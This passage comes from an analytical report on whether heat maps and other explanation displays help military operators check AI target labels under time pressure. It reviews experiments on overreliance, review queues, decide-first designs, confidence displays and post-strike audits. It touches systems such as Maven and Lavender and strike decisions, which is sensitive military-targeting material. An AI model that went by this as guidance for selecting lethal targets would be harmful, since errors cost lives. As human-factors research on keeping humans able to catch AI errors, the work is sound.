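Participants in a simulation also know that nobody will die and that researchers are recording their choices. Real operators face consequences, but also orders and routines. Early press reports claimed that Israeli personnel had only seconds to decide on targets proposed by an AI system called Lavender, which seems hard to reconcile with the aversion found in Israeli soldiers. Kahn and colleagues think these reports were probably wrong, and that the system's use reflected the confidence levels commanders had agreed to accept. If so, an individual operator's distrust may matter less than the confidence level commanders require. Operators can rely too much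 on an AI without any psychological bias if their armed force instructs them to trust it more than its accuracy warrants.

The smaller experiments could also have missed effects that matter. In the virtual-reality task, each display had roughly 845 usable decisions, and participants were wrong in about 23% of them. If the decisions were independent, the error rates for two displays had to differ by about six percentage points or more for the experiment to have at least an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Comparing the same soldiers across displays makes the experiment somewhat more sensitive, but it could still easily have missed an improvement of two or three points.

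Detecting the effect of a heat map would take far more data. In the earlier example of 100 identifications, the map raised the operator's accuracy from 89.5% to 91.2%. An experiment would need about 4,700 independent decisions with each display to have an 80% chance of detecting that improvement. It would need about 350 wrong labels per display to detect the accompanying fall from 40% to 30% in the share of wrong labels the operator rejected. If the AI is wrong 10% of the time, that means about 3,500 identifications per display.

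If ten operators each classified 100 images with each display, and the AI mislabelled one image in ten, they would see only 100 wrong labels per display in total. An experiment of that size would reliably detect a change in how often operators reject wrong labels only if the change was about 20 percentage points or more. Researchers could compensate by including more of the AI's errors, but operators might notice and become more suspicious than they would be at work.

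## What time pressure changes

A heat map takes time to read. An operator with only a few seconds per label has to take that time from something else, such as looking longer at the vehicle or checking the next detection. How much the operator gives up depends on where the time pressure comes from.

### Deadlines, queues and second tasks

A deadline on each decision limits how long an operator can spend on one detection. Suppose an operator has six seconds per vehicle and normally needs four. If reading a map adds one second, the operator still finishes in time, but if it adds three, the operator has to decide before completing the check.

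When detections arrive in a queue, the time limit applies to the whole batch. The operator can spend longer on the hard ones, but that leaves less time for the others. The US Army's goal of 1,000 decisions an hour creates this kind of pressure. A map that improves each check can then make the overall result worse, if using it takes so long that some detections go unchecked.

A second task takes attention as well as time. An operator who answers the radio while reviewing labels has to work out after each interruption which parts of the image they still need to check. A map might make it easier to resume, or it might be one more thing to keep track of.

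People in a hurry stop looking sooner, so they answer faster but make more mistakes (the speed–accuracy trade-off). *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* (Hua, Hancock and Carragher, 2025) cites an experiment in which people judged whether two photographs showed the same person. They were right about 60% of the time after seeing the pair for 0.2 seconds, and nearly 90% of the time with two seconds or no limit. Guessing would give 50%. Someone who had already looked for two seconds could have looked at a heat map for another second with very little loss of accuracy, but at 0.2 seconds anything that drew the eye away from the faces would have hurt accuracy much more.

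Time pressure can also change how people use the AI's label. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2023) suggests that people anchor on an AI's recommendation, starting from it and adjusting as they think, and that they stop adjusting sooner when short of time. An operator who sees the word "tank" before examining the vehicle could therefore be more likely to accept that label when rushed.

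### When a check is worth making

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, treat overreliance as a choice in which people weigh the effort of checking the AI against what they gain from a right answer. Accepting the AI's answer takes no effort, but the answer may be wrong. An explanation reduces overreliance only if it makes checking easier.

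For an operator, a simplified version of this account is an inequality. A check is worth making if:

e × d × V > k × t

Here e is the chance that the label is wrong, d is the chance that the check would reveal the error, and V is the value of catching it. On the other side, t is the number of seconds the check takes and k is the value of a second spent on something else. Time pressure raises k, so some checks that were worth making no longer are. A map makes checking more worthwhile only if it raises d proportionally more than t, or lowers t.

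Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their account in five studies with 731 participants, who worked on mazes with four possible exits. An AI suggested one exit and was right 80% of the time. Some participants also saw the AI's route drawn on the maze. When the AI was wrong, this route crossed a wall.

The drawn route reduced overreliance in the largest mazes (50 by 50 squares) but made no detectable difference in small and medium ones. People could solve a small maze almost as easily as they could check the route, so the route saved them little effort. When the researchers replaced the line with written directions ("left, up, right"), overreliance was higher than with the line and no lower than with the AI's answer alone, because the same information had become too laborious to check.

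In another version, the route turned blue after it crossed a wall, and overreliance fell to zero. Only 15 people saw this version, but it is a useful comparison with heat maps. The software could mark the mistake because it could detect a wall, whereas Grad-CAM has no rule for recognising that a truck is not a tank.

Participants also overrelied on the AI less when solving a maze correctly earned them 50 cents instead of one cent. Operators have much more at stake, which should make them check more carefully. But if their unit rewards them for the number of targets they process, they may have an incentive to check less.

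*You can only verify when you know the answer* seems to contradict the maze result. In this online experiment with 200 people, explanations that highlighted features reduced overreliance on the AI when decisions were easy. The effect disappeared as decisions became harder, and for the hardest ones the explanations might even have increased overreliance.

The two findings are consistent if the kind of explanation matters. Someone who could never solve a large maze can still see when a proposed route crosses a wall. A highlighted feature helps only a person who knows what it means, and people facing a hard decision often lack that knowledge. A heat map on a blurred vehicle is more like the highlighted feature than the route through the maze, so the difficulty of an image is not by itself a reason to expect the map to make checking easier.

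People may also skip the explanation. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) were surprised that participants in their online study often spent little time on the explanations. The cost-benefit account predicts this if people expect to gain little from reading, but boredom could also explain it.

### Twelve detections in 60 seconds

In an invented example, an operator has 60 seconds to review 12 detections. With labels alone, each check takes 5 seconds, so the operator checks all 12 and catches 40% of the AI's errors. With maps, each check takes 7.5 seconds, so the operator checks eight and the other four pass unchecked.

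The operator now looks at only two-thirds of the detections. To catch 40% of all errors, the catch rate r on the checked ones must satisfy:

(8/12) × r = 40%

This gives r = 60%. In general, if checks take 50% longer, the catch rate has to rise by 50% just to break even.

In this queue, a map that raised the rate from 40% to 50% would reduce the share of all errors caught from 40% to 33%. The same map would look like a success in an experiment without a time limit.

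The calculation assumes that every check takes the same time, that the operator makes no use of the maps on the last four detections, and that errors are as common among those four as among the rest. It also ignores correct labels that the operator wrongly rejects. If the operator could use confidence scores to leave the labels most likely to be correct until last, fewer errors would go unchecked. If 90% of the errors were among the eight checked detections, the break-even rate would fall from 60% to about 44%.

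Without a queue, it is much easier for the map to be useful. An operator with a full minute for one detection would have time for the extra 2.5 seconds, so any catch rate above 40% would be an improvement. But with a strict limit of six seconds per detection, the operator could never finish a 7.5-second check, even if no other detections were waiting.

The result also changes if the system holds back unchecked detections instead of passing them. Suppose the operator works through ten such minutes, with 120 detections, and one label in ten is wrong:

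| Ten minutes, 12 wrong labels | Wrong labels approved | Detections held back |
|---|---|---|
| Labels alone, all checked | 7.2 | 0 |
| Maps, 40% catch rate, unchecked labels pass | 8.8 | 0 |
| Maps, 60% catch rate, unchecked labels pass | 7.2 | 0 |
| Maps, 40% catch rate, unchecked labels held back | 4.8 | 40 |

Holding back the unchecked detections reduces wrong approvals even if the map does not improve the checks. An operator who saw only the labels, checked the same 80 detections and held back the other 40 would also approve 4.8 wrong labels, and would have more than three minutes to spare. A fair test of the map would allow operators 7.5 seconds per detection both with and without it.

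The rule's drawback is that 36 of the 40 labels it holds back are right. If new detections keep arriving at the same rate, the backlog grows by 240 an hour, and moving targets may be gone before anyone reviews them.

Every system with a deadline needs a default for unanswered items. *Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage* describes a simulation that treated an image as containing no gun or knife if there was no response after 20 seconds. At an airport, that default would let a dangerous bag through. In targeting, a default of "no target" would protect a civilian truck but could leave a launcher in place.

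### AI advice under a time limit

*Effects of Time Pressure on the Use of an Automated Decision Support System* (2010), a paper on planning missile strikes, states a common hypothesis that people rely more on automation when they are short of time, to cope with the extra workload. Experiments on other tasks partly support it.

Swaroop and colleagues asked people to choose medicines for imaginary aliens by applying logical rules to their symptoms. The AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, a second-best one 20% and a wrong one 20%, and named a symptom that led to its recommendation. In the main experiment, 316 people worked for 20 minutes, either without timers or with a queue and a soft deadline, where one timer covered the whole session and another suggested 60 seconds per puzzle.

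| AI recommendation | Accuracy, no timers → timers | Seconds per puzzle | Overreliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66% → 51% | 86 → 44 | – |
| Shown with the puzzle | 77% → 74% | 76 → 41 | 41% → 59% |
| Shown after the person's first answer | 79% → 76% | 79 → 55 | 36% → 44% |

Overreliance here means giving the AI's answer when it was wrong or second best. When the recommendation was on screen from the start, people under time pressure were only three points less accurate than people without time pressure, but they overrelied much more. Measuring only accuracy would have missed this difference in overreliance.

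The faster pace also increased the number of mistakes made in a given time. At the average speeds in the table, a person who saw the recommendation with the puzzle would complete about 16 puzzles in 20 minutes without timers and 29 with them. In that time, they would accept about 2.6 wrong or second-best recommendations without timers and 6.9 with them.

In an earlier experiment with 159 people, Swaroop and colleagues switched the timers on and off every five minutes. People who had worked under time pressure stayed fast after the timers were switched off. Operators who learn to review labels at wartime speed might also keep rushing when they have more time, although a short session of puzzles is weak evidence for such a habit.

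The explanations in this study were easy to verify, so they should have been more useful than a typical heat map. But everyone who received a recommendation also received its explanation. The study therefore measured how time pressure affected the two together, and did not measure what the explanation added.

Hua and colleagues used images and a stricter limit. Their 129 participants saw each pair of faces for 2, 5 or 10 seconds before the pictures disappeared. They answered "same person" or "different people", saw a simulated face-recognition system's answer without a heat map, and could then change their own. Participants knew that the system was right 92.3% of the time.

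| Viewing time | Accuracy of first answer | Accuracy after the AI's answer |
|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 62.8% | 77.6% |
| 5 seconds | 65.5% | 79.3% |
| 10 seconds | 67.6% | 79.8% |

The first-answer figures are calculated from the published averages. The AI helped most at two seconds, where it added 14.8 points, compared with 12.2 at ten seconds. People also switched between "same" and "different" more often at two seconds. Hua and colleagues point out that this is partly because people's first answers were worse, so the AI disagreed with them more often. The extra switching is therefore weak evidence that people trusted the AI more.

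When the AI was wrong, people's accuracy fell after they saw its answer, by a relative 44.4% at two seconds, 45.3% at five and 31.1% at ten. The differences between these conditions were not statistically significant, and the AI made only two errors in each, so they are weak evidence that time pressure increases overreliance. Participants also had to judge the AI's answer from memory, whereas an operator who still has the image on screen can look again if there is time.

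Even with ten seconds, participants did much worse than the 92.3% they would have scored by accepting every AI answer. They overrode many correct answers and failed to catch many of the wrong ones, so the same people relied on the AI both too much and too little.

### Advice before or after the person's own answer

The order of events may determine whether advice protects people from time pressure. Rieger and Manzey (2020) tested this in *Human performance consequences of automated decision aids*, using simulated X-ray images of luggage. Participants had 4.5 or 9 seconds to inspect each image. Some worked alone, and others had a decision aid with high or low reliability.

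In the first of two luggage-screening experiments, people received the aid's advice before they inspected the luggage, and a shorter time limit made performance worse with or without the aid. In the second, the advice came after the inspection, and the shorter limit worsened performance only for people working without the aid. In both experiments, people with the aid mostly did worse than the aid would have done by itself.

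Hua and colleagues found similar results. Their AI also gave its answer last, and it narrowed the gap between the ten-second and two-second time limits from 4.8 points to 2.2. On this evidence, a system like Maven, which shows its label first, protects the operator less from the effects of a short deadline than one that gives its advice after the operator has looked.

The effect of time pressure also depends on which step is shortened. Swaroop and colleagues describe work by Cao and colleagues in which people answered first and then saw the AI's advice. Less time for the first look did not consistently increase reliance on the AI, while less time to revise the answer usually reduced reliance. People without time to reconsider may keep their starting answer, which for an operator could be the AI's label.

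Time pressure does not always make people rely more on an aid either. Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey (2021), in *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, gave people 5 or 10 seconds per X-ray and found no evidence that those with less time relied more on the aid. The aid was right 85% of the time, and a hurried person has less reason to rely on an aid that makes noticeable mistakes.

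All these experiments limited people's time but didn't give them a second task. An operator who reviews labels while monitoring the radio could respond differently, because listening may interfere with looking even when there is enough time for both.

### Heat maps and a time limit together

Very little research combines a time limit with a visual explanation. Only ten of the 68 studies in Müller's review measured how long people took. In most of the others, an explanation map could have slowed people considerably without anyone recording it.

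The closest match is a master's thesis by Greinecker (2025), *Investigating the Temporal Aspects of AI Explanations*. It used *Where's Waldo?* pictures, in which people search a crowded scene for one small figure. The 239 participants saw an AI's suggestion about whether Waldo was visible, and had a time limit for half of their decisions. One group saw only the suggestion, and the others also saw a confidence value, a mock-up of a LIME map, or both. The suggestion-only group allows a fair comparison, but the maps did not come from a real classifier and the pictures were drawings.

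The time limit made people less accurate, less confident and more likely to agree with the AI. The maps also increased agreement with the AI and made people faster, but they did not increase the number of correct answers.

The extra agreement came mainly when the AI had correctly found Waldo and when it had missed him. Agreeing was right in the first case. In the second, the maps made people more likely to accept that he wasn't there, as an operator might accept that an area contains no launcher when one is hidden under a net. Highlights in the wrong places may have used up people's attention or made the AI's search look thorough.

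The time limit and the maps therefore both made people more likely to agree with the AI. Greinecker's abstract reports the two effects separately, so it doesn't show whether maps increase agreement more when time is short. If the effects add together, a hurried operator with a map would be the least likely to notice a target the AI missed.

*How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) combined time limits and financial incentives with several kinds of explanation in a task where people identified spam reviews. The effects depended on the combination, so explanations do not consistently become more or less useful under pressure. The task used text, and the results may differ for pictures.

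### When a map saves time

Supporters of heat maps can reject the assumption that a map slows people down. In a cluttered scene, an operator may spend most of the available time finding the right place to look. If the map shows that place, each check takes less time, and the queue calculation comes out better with the map than without it.

Suppose the 60-second queue has 15 detections and a map shortens each check from 5 seconds to 4. With labels alone, the operator checks 12 of the 15 and catches 32% of all errors. With maps, the operator can check all 15 and needs to catch only 32% of the errors to do as well. Maps could therefore make each check a little less careful without reducing the total number of errors caught.

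The faster responses in Greinecker's study support this argument. So does the large maze, where the line directed people to the few squares that mattered. But the sonar operators were slower with maps, perhaps because they had to classify an object rather than find it among many others.

But people can save time by not looking at something important. *The benefits and costs of explainable artificial intelligence in visual quality control* (2024) tracked people's eyes while they looked for faulty products in a mould. Highlights reduced the time they spent searching the rest of the mould, so they looked at the fault less often. People varied a lot, so some may have kept searching. Hua and colleagues also cite a study in which people with an automated aid searched less of each simulated medical image under greater time pressure.

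A shorter search is useful when the map is right, but a wrong map can lead operators to miss targets, so an experiment has to measure missed targets as well as time. If operators are two seconds faster on every image with a map but miss more launchers outside the coloured area, they are saving time by not finishing the search.

Maven's yellow boxes already save much of the search time that a heatmap could save. A heatmap could help more when a classifier labels a whole satellite image "launcher present" without drawing a box. The operator would otherwise have to search the entire scene, and even a coarse patch of colour could shorten the search.

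## Whether other displays or other uses serve better

An operator with two seconds for extra information might gain more from a picture of a known tank or the classifier's second choice than from a heat map. Zelnio and Fendley tested such aids with 30 participants, who classified vehicles in optical, infrared and radar images, either with no aid or with one of four aids that combined confidence scores, a second candidate label and reference images.

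Unaided participants were right 63.7% of the time. With an aid, accuracy was about 81% to 87%, depending on the aid. People also took longer, as the mean decision time rose from 4.9 seconds to as much as 8.7. At those two speeds, a minute of work would give these results:

| Average per minute | No aid (4.9 seconds) | Slowest aid (8.7 seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicles classified | 12.2 | 6.9 |
| Right | 7.8 | 5.6 to 6.0 |
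| Wrong | 4.4 | 0.9 to 1.3 |

The slowest aid would remove more than two-thirds of the wrong identifications, but the operator would check little more than half as many vehicles and identify fewer correctly. The aid is worth using if the remaining vehicles can wait, but not if the system approves them unchecked.

The weakest aid beat no aid by about 17 points, and the best aid beat the weakest by only about six. Most of the improvement was therefore present with even the weakest aid, and it may be due more to the AI's proposed label than to the information displayed with it. An operator using a system like Maven already has the label, so the six-point difference is a better guide to how much a richer display could help.

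None of the four aids was a heat map, so the study can't show whether a map would have helped more or less than a reference image. The mine hunters' results don't settle this either, because their maps were compared with the software's label rather than with no aid.

Chan (2017), in *Agent Transparency for Intelligent Target Identification in the Maritime Domain*, describes a similar trade-off in an experiment by Helldin on target classification. Participants had either no support, the software's proposed answer, or the answer with its reasoning. Showing more of the software's working improved performance but increased decision time and workload. The display with reasoning also contained far more information than the other two, so the reasoning may not have caused the gain. Chan also cites a surveillance experiment by Rovira and colleagues in which background information about the software's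 decision helped only when the task was demanding, so extra information may be more useful to busy operators.

### Maps against other explanations

Müller found 25 studies that compared ordinary saliency maps with extended versions or with other types of explanation. The ordinary maps did worse in 19 (76%) and better in about four. This result is more consistent than the one for maps against no explanation, but it is probably biased. In about half of the publications she reviewed, the user study was an add-on to evaluate a technical innovation, and researchers who have built a new explanation have a reason to compare it with an ordinary map. The percentage also doesn't show how much better the alternatives were.

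Many of the better alternatives used examples, in which the software shows a few similar pictures from its training data or a typical member of the class. Examples did better than maps when people classified images, worked out which features mattered or looked for biases. An operator could be shown three stored pictures of military trucks beside the truck on the screen, and could then compare the wheels, cab and cargo bed directly. This comparison is closer to the kind of check that Fok and Weld recommend than looking at a patch of colour.

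Maps sometimes worked better than examples. Cau and colleagues found that maps led to more accurate decisions when the AI was wrong but confident. Yang and colleagues found that maps were better when the AI misclassified a familiar kind of image, while examples were better when it correctly classified an unfamiliar one. Examples might therefore help an operator accept a correct label for a rare vehicle, but be less useful for catching a confident mistake about a common one.

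Other researchers kept the map, which shows where the classifier found its evidence, and added information about what it found there. Some displays add training pictures that resemble the highlighted area, some blend a generated picture of the concept into the image, and some list a score for each concept. Such combinations were more helpful than the map alone in every study of them that Müller reviewed. In the earlier example of the truck beside a barn, the map's colour on the cargo bed could mean a gun mount or a tarpaulin. If the matching training pictures all showed tarpaulins, the operator would know that the label rested on weak evidence.

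Using several maps for one image also helped. One team paired the usual map with a second one showing areas the AI might process incorrectly, and another arranged maps in a tree that showed how the AI's confidence changed with different parts of the image. An analyst with an hour could plausibly follow a tree of maps, but an operator with ten seconds is much less likely to manage it. Most of the studies in the review did not measure time, so there is no reliable estimate of how much longer these displays take to read.

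If a buyer still wants heat maps, new and experienced operators may do better with different designs. In a study of radiologists looking for broken bones, those with more expertise did better with detailed maps than with coarse ones. Those with less expertise did better with a traditional heat map than with one that used red or blue to mark whether a fracture was present.

### Showing how sure the AI is

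A confidence score takes less space than a heat map and probably less time to read. It also helps people match their agreement to the AI's confidence, which maps did not do in Cau and colleagues' experiment. Adding maps to a display that already had scores sometimes improved performance, sometimes made no difference and in one study made it worse.

Spain (2009) gave 115 participants a simulated radar task in which they looked for hidden enemy targets with advice from an imperfect aid. The aid stated 75%, 50% or 25% confidence, which influenced how much participants trusted and followed it. Stated confidence is useful only if it is accurate, which it was not for the experimental Air Force AI.

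Gardony, Whitig and Okano (2024), in *Visualizing Uncertain Real Time Threat Information in Augmented Reality Aided Target Recognition*, tested moving displays of uncertainty on active-duty soldiers. They extended the virtual-reality checkpoint task, in which a virtual soldier in blended camouflage walks towards the participant. In this version he started 50 or 75 metres away, and participants also had to watch nearby windows for a civilian. In one condition participants saw only a box around the virtual soldier, and in the other two a bar or a row of ten dots above the box showed the AI's estimate of how likely he was to be an enemy. The estimate changed ten times a second, and became more accurate and less uncertain as he came closer.

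The researchers analysed data from 29 of the 36 participants and found little evidence that the displays changed the overall error rate, but the displays did seem to change the kind of error. With the box alone, soldiers were cautious about calling anyone an enemy and were usually right when they did. For distant figures in an unblended pattern, an estimated 18% of "enemy" answers with the box were wrong, meaning the figure was a friendly soldier, compared with 33% with the dots and 39% with the bar.

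The estimates are imprecise. The ranges for the box (6% to 34%) and the dots (20% to 47%) overlap, and the range printed for the bar doesn't contain the bar's estimate. Gardony and colleagues think the pattern shows that soldiers trusted the AI more when the target was hard to see. If that is right, soldiers relied more on the AI's estimate when the target was far away, which is also when the AI's estimate was least accurate.

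We don't know how much time the visualisations add, because a coding error delayed the distant trials by about a second and the researchers dropped the comparison of response times. Participants answered in 3.3 seconds on average, compared with 15.7 in the earlier version of the task, because the researchers had added points and a small chance that a trial would end early.

### Asking for help, or answering first

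Some designs keep the same explanation but change when people see it. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) argue in *To Trust or to Think* that people rarely study each explanation and instead rely on a general opinion of the AI, so a better explanation changes little unless something makes them think. The researchers call designs that prompt this thinking "cognitive forcing functions", a term from medicine, where examples include checklists and diagnostic time-outs.

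Their 199 participants, recruited online, looked at pictures of meals. They had to choose the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and replace it with one that tasted similar but contained less. A simulated AI recognised the ingredients and suggested replacements, with figures for carbohydrate and flavour. Some people saw all this at once, with or without a warning when the AI was uncertain. Others used one of three forcing designs:

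- **On request.** The suggestion and explanation appeared only if the person clicked a button.
- **Decide first.** The person answered alone, then saw the AI's suggestion and could change the answer.
- **Wait.** A message said the AI was processing the image, and the suggestion appeared after 30 seconds.

Together, the forcing designs significantly reduced overreliance compared with showing the explanation immediately, but people still followed wrong suggestions in cases where they would have done better alone. People gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most. The benefit was larger for people who enjoy effortful thinking, so the average may overstate the benefit for operators who don't.

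The experiment used food and had no deadline, and its designs would slow an operator by very different amounts. A 30-second wait would take up more than 40% of the 72 seconds per decision implied by the 18th Airborne's goal. An explanation on request adds time only when the operator asks for it. If a label takes 5 seconds to check and an explanation adds 2.5, an operator who requested one for every fifth label would average 5.5 seconds per label. That is almost 11 labels a minute, compared with eight if every label came with an explanation.

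The saving depends on operators asking for explanations at the right times. Operators ask when a detection looks doubtful, so they would not ask about a farm lorry that looks exactly like an army truck. The system could automatically add explanations for high-risk detections, as the defence detector described by Al-Omari and colleagues does, but it would first have to identify which detections are high-risk.

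The option with the best evidence under time pressure is to have operators decide before they see the AI's advice. In the luggage-screening experiments, a shorter time limit hurt the performance of people who saw the advice before looking, but not of those who received it afterwards. In the first of Swaroop and colleagues' alien-medicine experiments, people who answered before seeing the AI's recommendation took 56 seconds per puzzle when timed, against 39 for people who saw it from the start. Their accuracy was 75% against 72%, and they followed 42% of the AI's wrong or second-best recommendations, against 56%.

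Over ten minutes, the people who answered first would complete about 11 puzzles and accept 1.8 poor recommendations, while the others would complete about 15 and accept 3.4. Roughly half of the reduction in accepted poor recommendations comes from doing fewer puzzles rather than from judging each one better. The difference in overreliance was not statistically significant in this experiment, but it was in the larger one that followed.

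Deciding before seeing the AI's answer might slow experts down less. Swaroop and colleagues cite work by Fogliato and colleagues, who found no difference in time between deciding first and seeing the AI's answer first. The same work suggests that experts who have already made the effort of deciding may pay less attention to the AI when it is right.

Showing advice only some of the time can also backfire. In Swaroop and colleagues' first experiment, some people received a random mixture of no advice, early advice and late advice. Under time pressure they were right only 65% of the time, less often than people who always received one kind of advice. In the second experiment, which had no time pressure, people relied more heavily on early advice when they received it only occasionally. A navy or army that hid the AI's label on random images to keep its operators alert might therefore lead them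 to trust the label more when it appeared.

How much a person overrelied on the AI in the first half of a session predicted how much they did in the second. An armed force could therefore require only the operators who accept too many wrong labels to identify the target before seeing the AI's label. That would limit the delay, but the puzzle results don't show that the tendency lasts from one week to the next.

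In a system like Maven, a decide-first display could still draw the box, to show the operator where to look, but withhold the label, such as "tank", until the operator had typed an answer. Nobody appears to have tested this on targeting images.

Deliberately leaving out part of an explanation is another way to make people think. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* reports two studies in which people found the shortest route through a network (264 participants) or corrected short texts (210 participants). Partial explanations reduced overreliance. This only weakly supports using heat maps, which are also partial but don't show what they omit.

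### Pointing to what the operator missed

Heat maps and labels direct attention to what the AI has used or found. A cue can instead respond to what the person has not looked at. In *Eyes on the Mission*, Jei, Demir and Sasangohar (2026) built such a system for a simulated command centre, where participants supervised three drones protecting a convoy while an eye-tracker followed their gaze. If a drone was destroyed or the convoy entered a threat zone and the participant didn't notice within three seconds, the display showed a message, a change of colour or a blinking box. It showed nothing if they were already looking at the right place.

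The 25 participants were students, mostly with military training. Each did one mission with the cues and one without, and was scored on the convoy's condition, the time taken and the number of late strikes. Participants who did the mission without cues first scored significantly higher with the cues, but there was no detectable difference among those who started with the cues. Practice may therefore account for part of the gain, as Jei and colleagues acknowledge.

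The cues had no significant effect on how soon people made their first decision after an interruption. For complex decisions, the median was 7 seconds with cues and 11 without. For simple ones, it was 5 seconds with cues and 4 without. Most participants said they hadn't noticed the cues, which suggests that the cues weren't a burden but makes it harder to explain how they helped.

In image review, a similar system could warn an operator who was about to accept "tank" without having looked at the turret, and it would not delay operators who had already looked. But the three-second threshold would have to be much shorter for an operator with only a few seconds per image, and the eye-tracker would have to distinguish a look at the turret from a look at the tracks beside it. The system also has to detect what the operator has missed. The convoy simulation had a record of when a drone was destroyed,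 but a detector that misses a launcher can't warn the operator about it.

Displays seem to help more when they highlight selectively. Jei and colleagues describe an experiment in which Frame and colleagues tested two aids for finding the important parts of a scene in military intelligence. One highlighted every person and vehicle, and the other highlighted only the most relevant items, including less obvious ones such as weapons and gas canisters. People did better with the second aid, which highlighted fewer things.

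### Testing the classifier before deployment

A developer who has a week to test a classifier has time to study its heat maps. Of the AI-focused uses, this one also has the most favourable evidence, since people who saw maps were better at recognising that a classifier relied on snow or some other false cue. Müller also describes two interview studies in which professional AI developers used maps to form and test ideas about which features a model relied on. Maps also helped developers understand that a model could be faulty even when its answers were right. This is valuable for military use, because a classifier that recognises tanks by the sand around them may pass every test carried out in a desert.

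Whether people notice that an AI is relying on a flaw in its data can depend on which map they see. In a study by Achtibat and colleagues, Grad-CAM helped people judge this, but people shown Integrated Gradients did no better than chance. In another experiment, people shown maps could not always tell whether an AI had used the picture or a caption printed on it.

Some developers also mistakenly stopped looking for problems once they had found an apparent one in a few examples. They could not always tell whether that problem affected the whole dataset, or what to do about it.

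A developer needs to inspect more than a few maps to find a false cue reliably. If the cue affects 2% of images, a developer who inspects 50 random maps has a 36% chance of seeing none of the affected ones. With 200 maps, the chance falls to about 2%. At five seconds each, 200 maps take less than 17 minutes, which a developer can easily spare but an operator with a queue cannot. The calculation assumes that the developer recognises the cue on sight, which is less likely if it is a faint difference in radar brightness.

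When a heat map looks suspicious, the developer should therefore run a test that doesn't depend on maps. If the map highlights sand, the developer can place the same vehicle on grass and see whether the label changes. For radar classifiers, tests that blacked out the vehicle or the background measured reliance on the background more directly than any heat map could.

### Training operators

Müller's review includes novices who learned from maps shown as feedback, which suggests that maps could also be used in training. Trainees could learn in the same way which parts of a vehicle distinguish a rocket launcher from a lorry. They would have no deadline during the lesson and would not need to read a map on duty. Analysts who already know the vehicles may gain less.

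Teaching operators to recognise when the AI fails is harder. If the results with huskies and foxes carry over to target identification, a course might teach operators to distrust a classifier in snowy terrain without helping them notice when it confuses similar trucks.

Trainees can also learn the wrong lesson from maps. According to Müller, people tend to assume that the features highlighted in correctly classified images are relevant and those in misclassified images are not. If every example an instructor shows with colour on the turret has a correct label, trainees could come to believe that colour there means the label is correct. Including wrong labels with the same colouring would counter this. The lessons might also go out of date when the contractor updates the classifier, since a new version can fail in different ways.

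### Reviewing a strike afterwards

A reviewer has time to examine a map, but there is very little evidence that doing so would help. The closest experiment concerned cyberattacks on drones, not images or strikes. In *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection*, Nguyen, Mai Xuan and colleagues (2026) asked 57 people with some experience of AI to audit 20 alerts after the event. The software's verdict was right for 14 and wrong for six. One group saw only the verdict, while the others could request explanations from a dashboard or a chatbot.

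| Result | Verdict only | Dashboard | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 62% | 74% | 71% |
| Agreement with the software | 74% | 86% | 89% |
| Kept a right first answer when the software was wrong | 57% | 29% | 11% |

Explanations raised the auditors' accuracy, but only to barely above the 70% they would have scored by accepting every verdict from the software. Auditors with explanations also abandoned their own correct judgements far more often than those without. A review is meant to find out whether the software or the operator made a mistake, so an explanation that makes reviewers defer to the software could defeat that purpose.

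Investigators could still use a heat map for the narrow purpose of checking whether the classifier had relied on the vehicle or on something beside it. They would need the original image, the exact version of the classifier and the settings used that day. They would also need a label from the classifier for the map to explain, and the reported errors behind the Minab strike did not involve one.

Even a faithful map would not show why the operator accepted the label. To understand that, a reviewer would need a record of what was on the screen, how long the operator looked at it, and what the operator thought the object was before the AI answered. A decide-first display would record the operator's initial judgement automatically.
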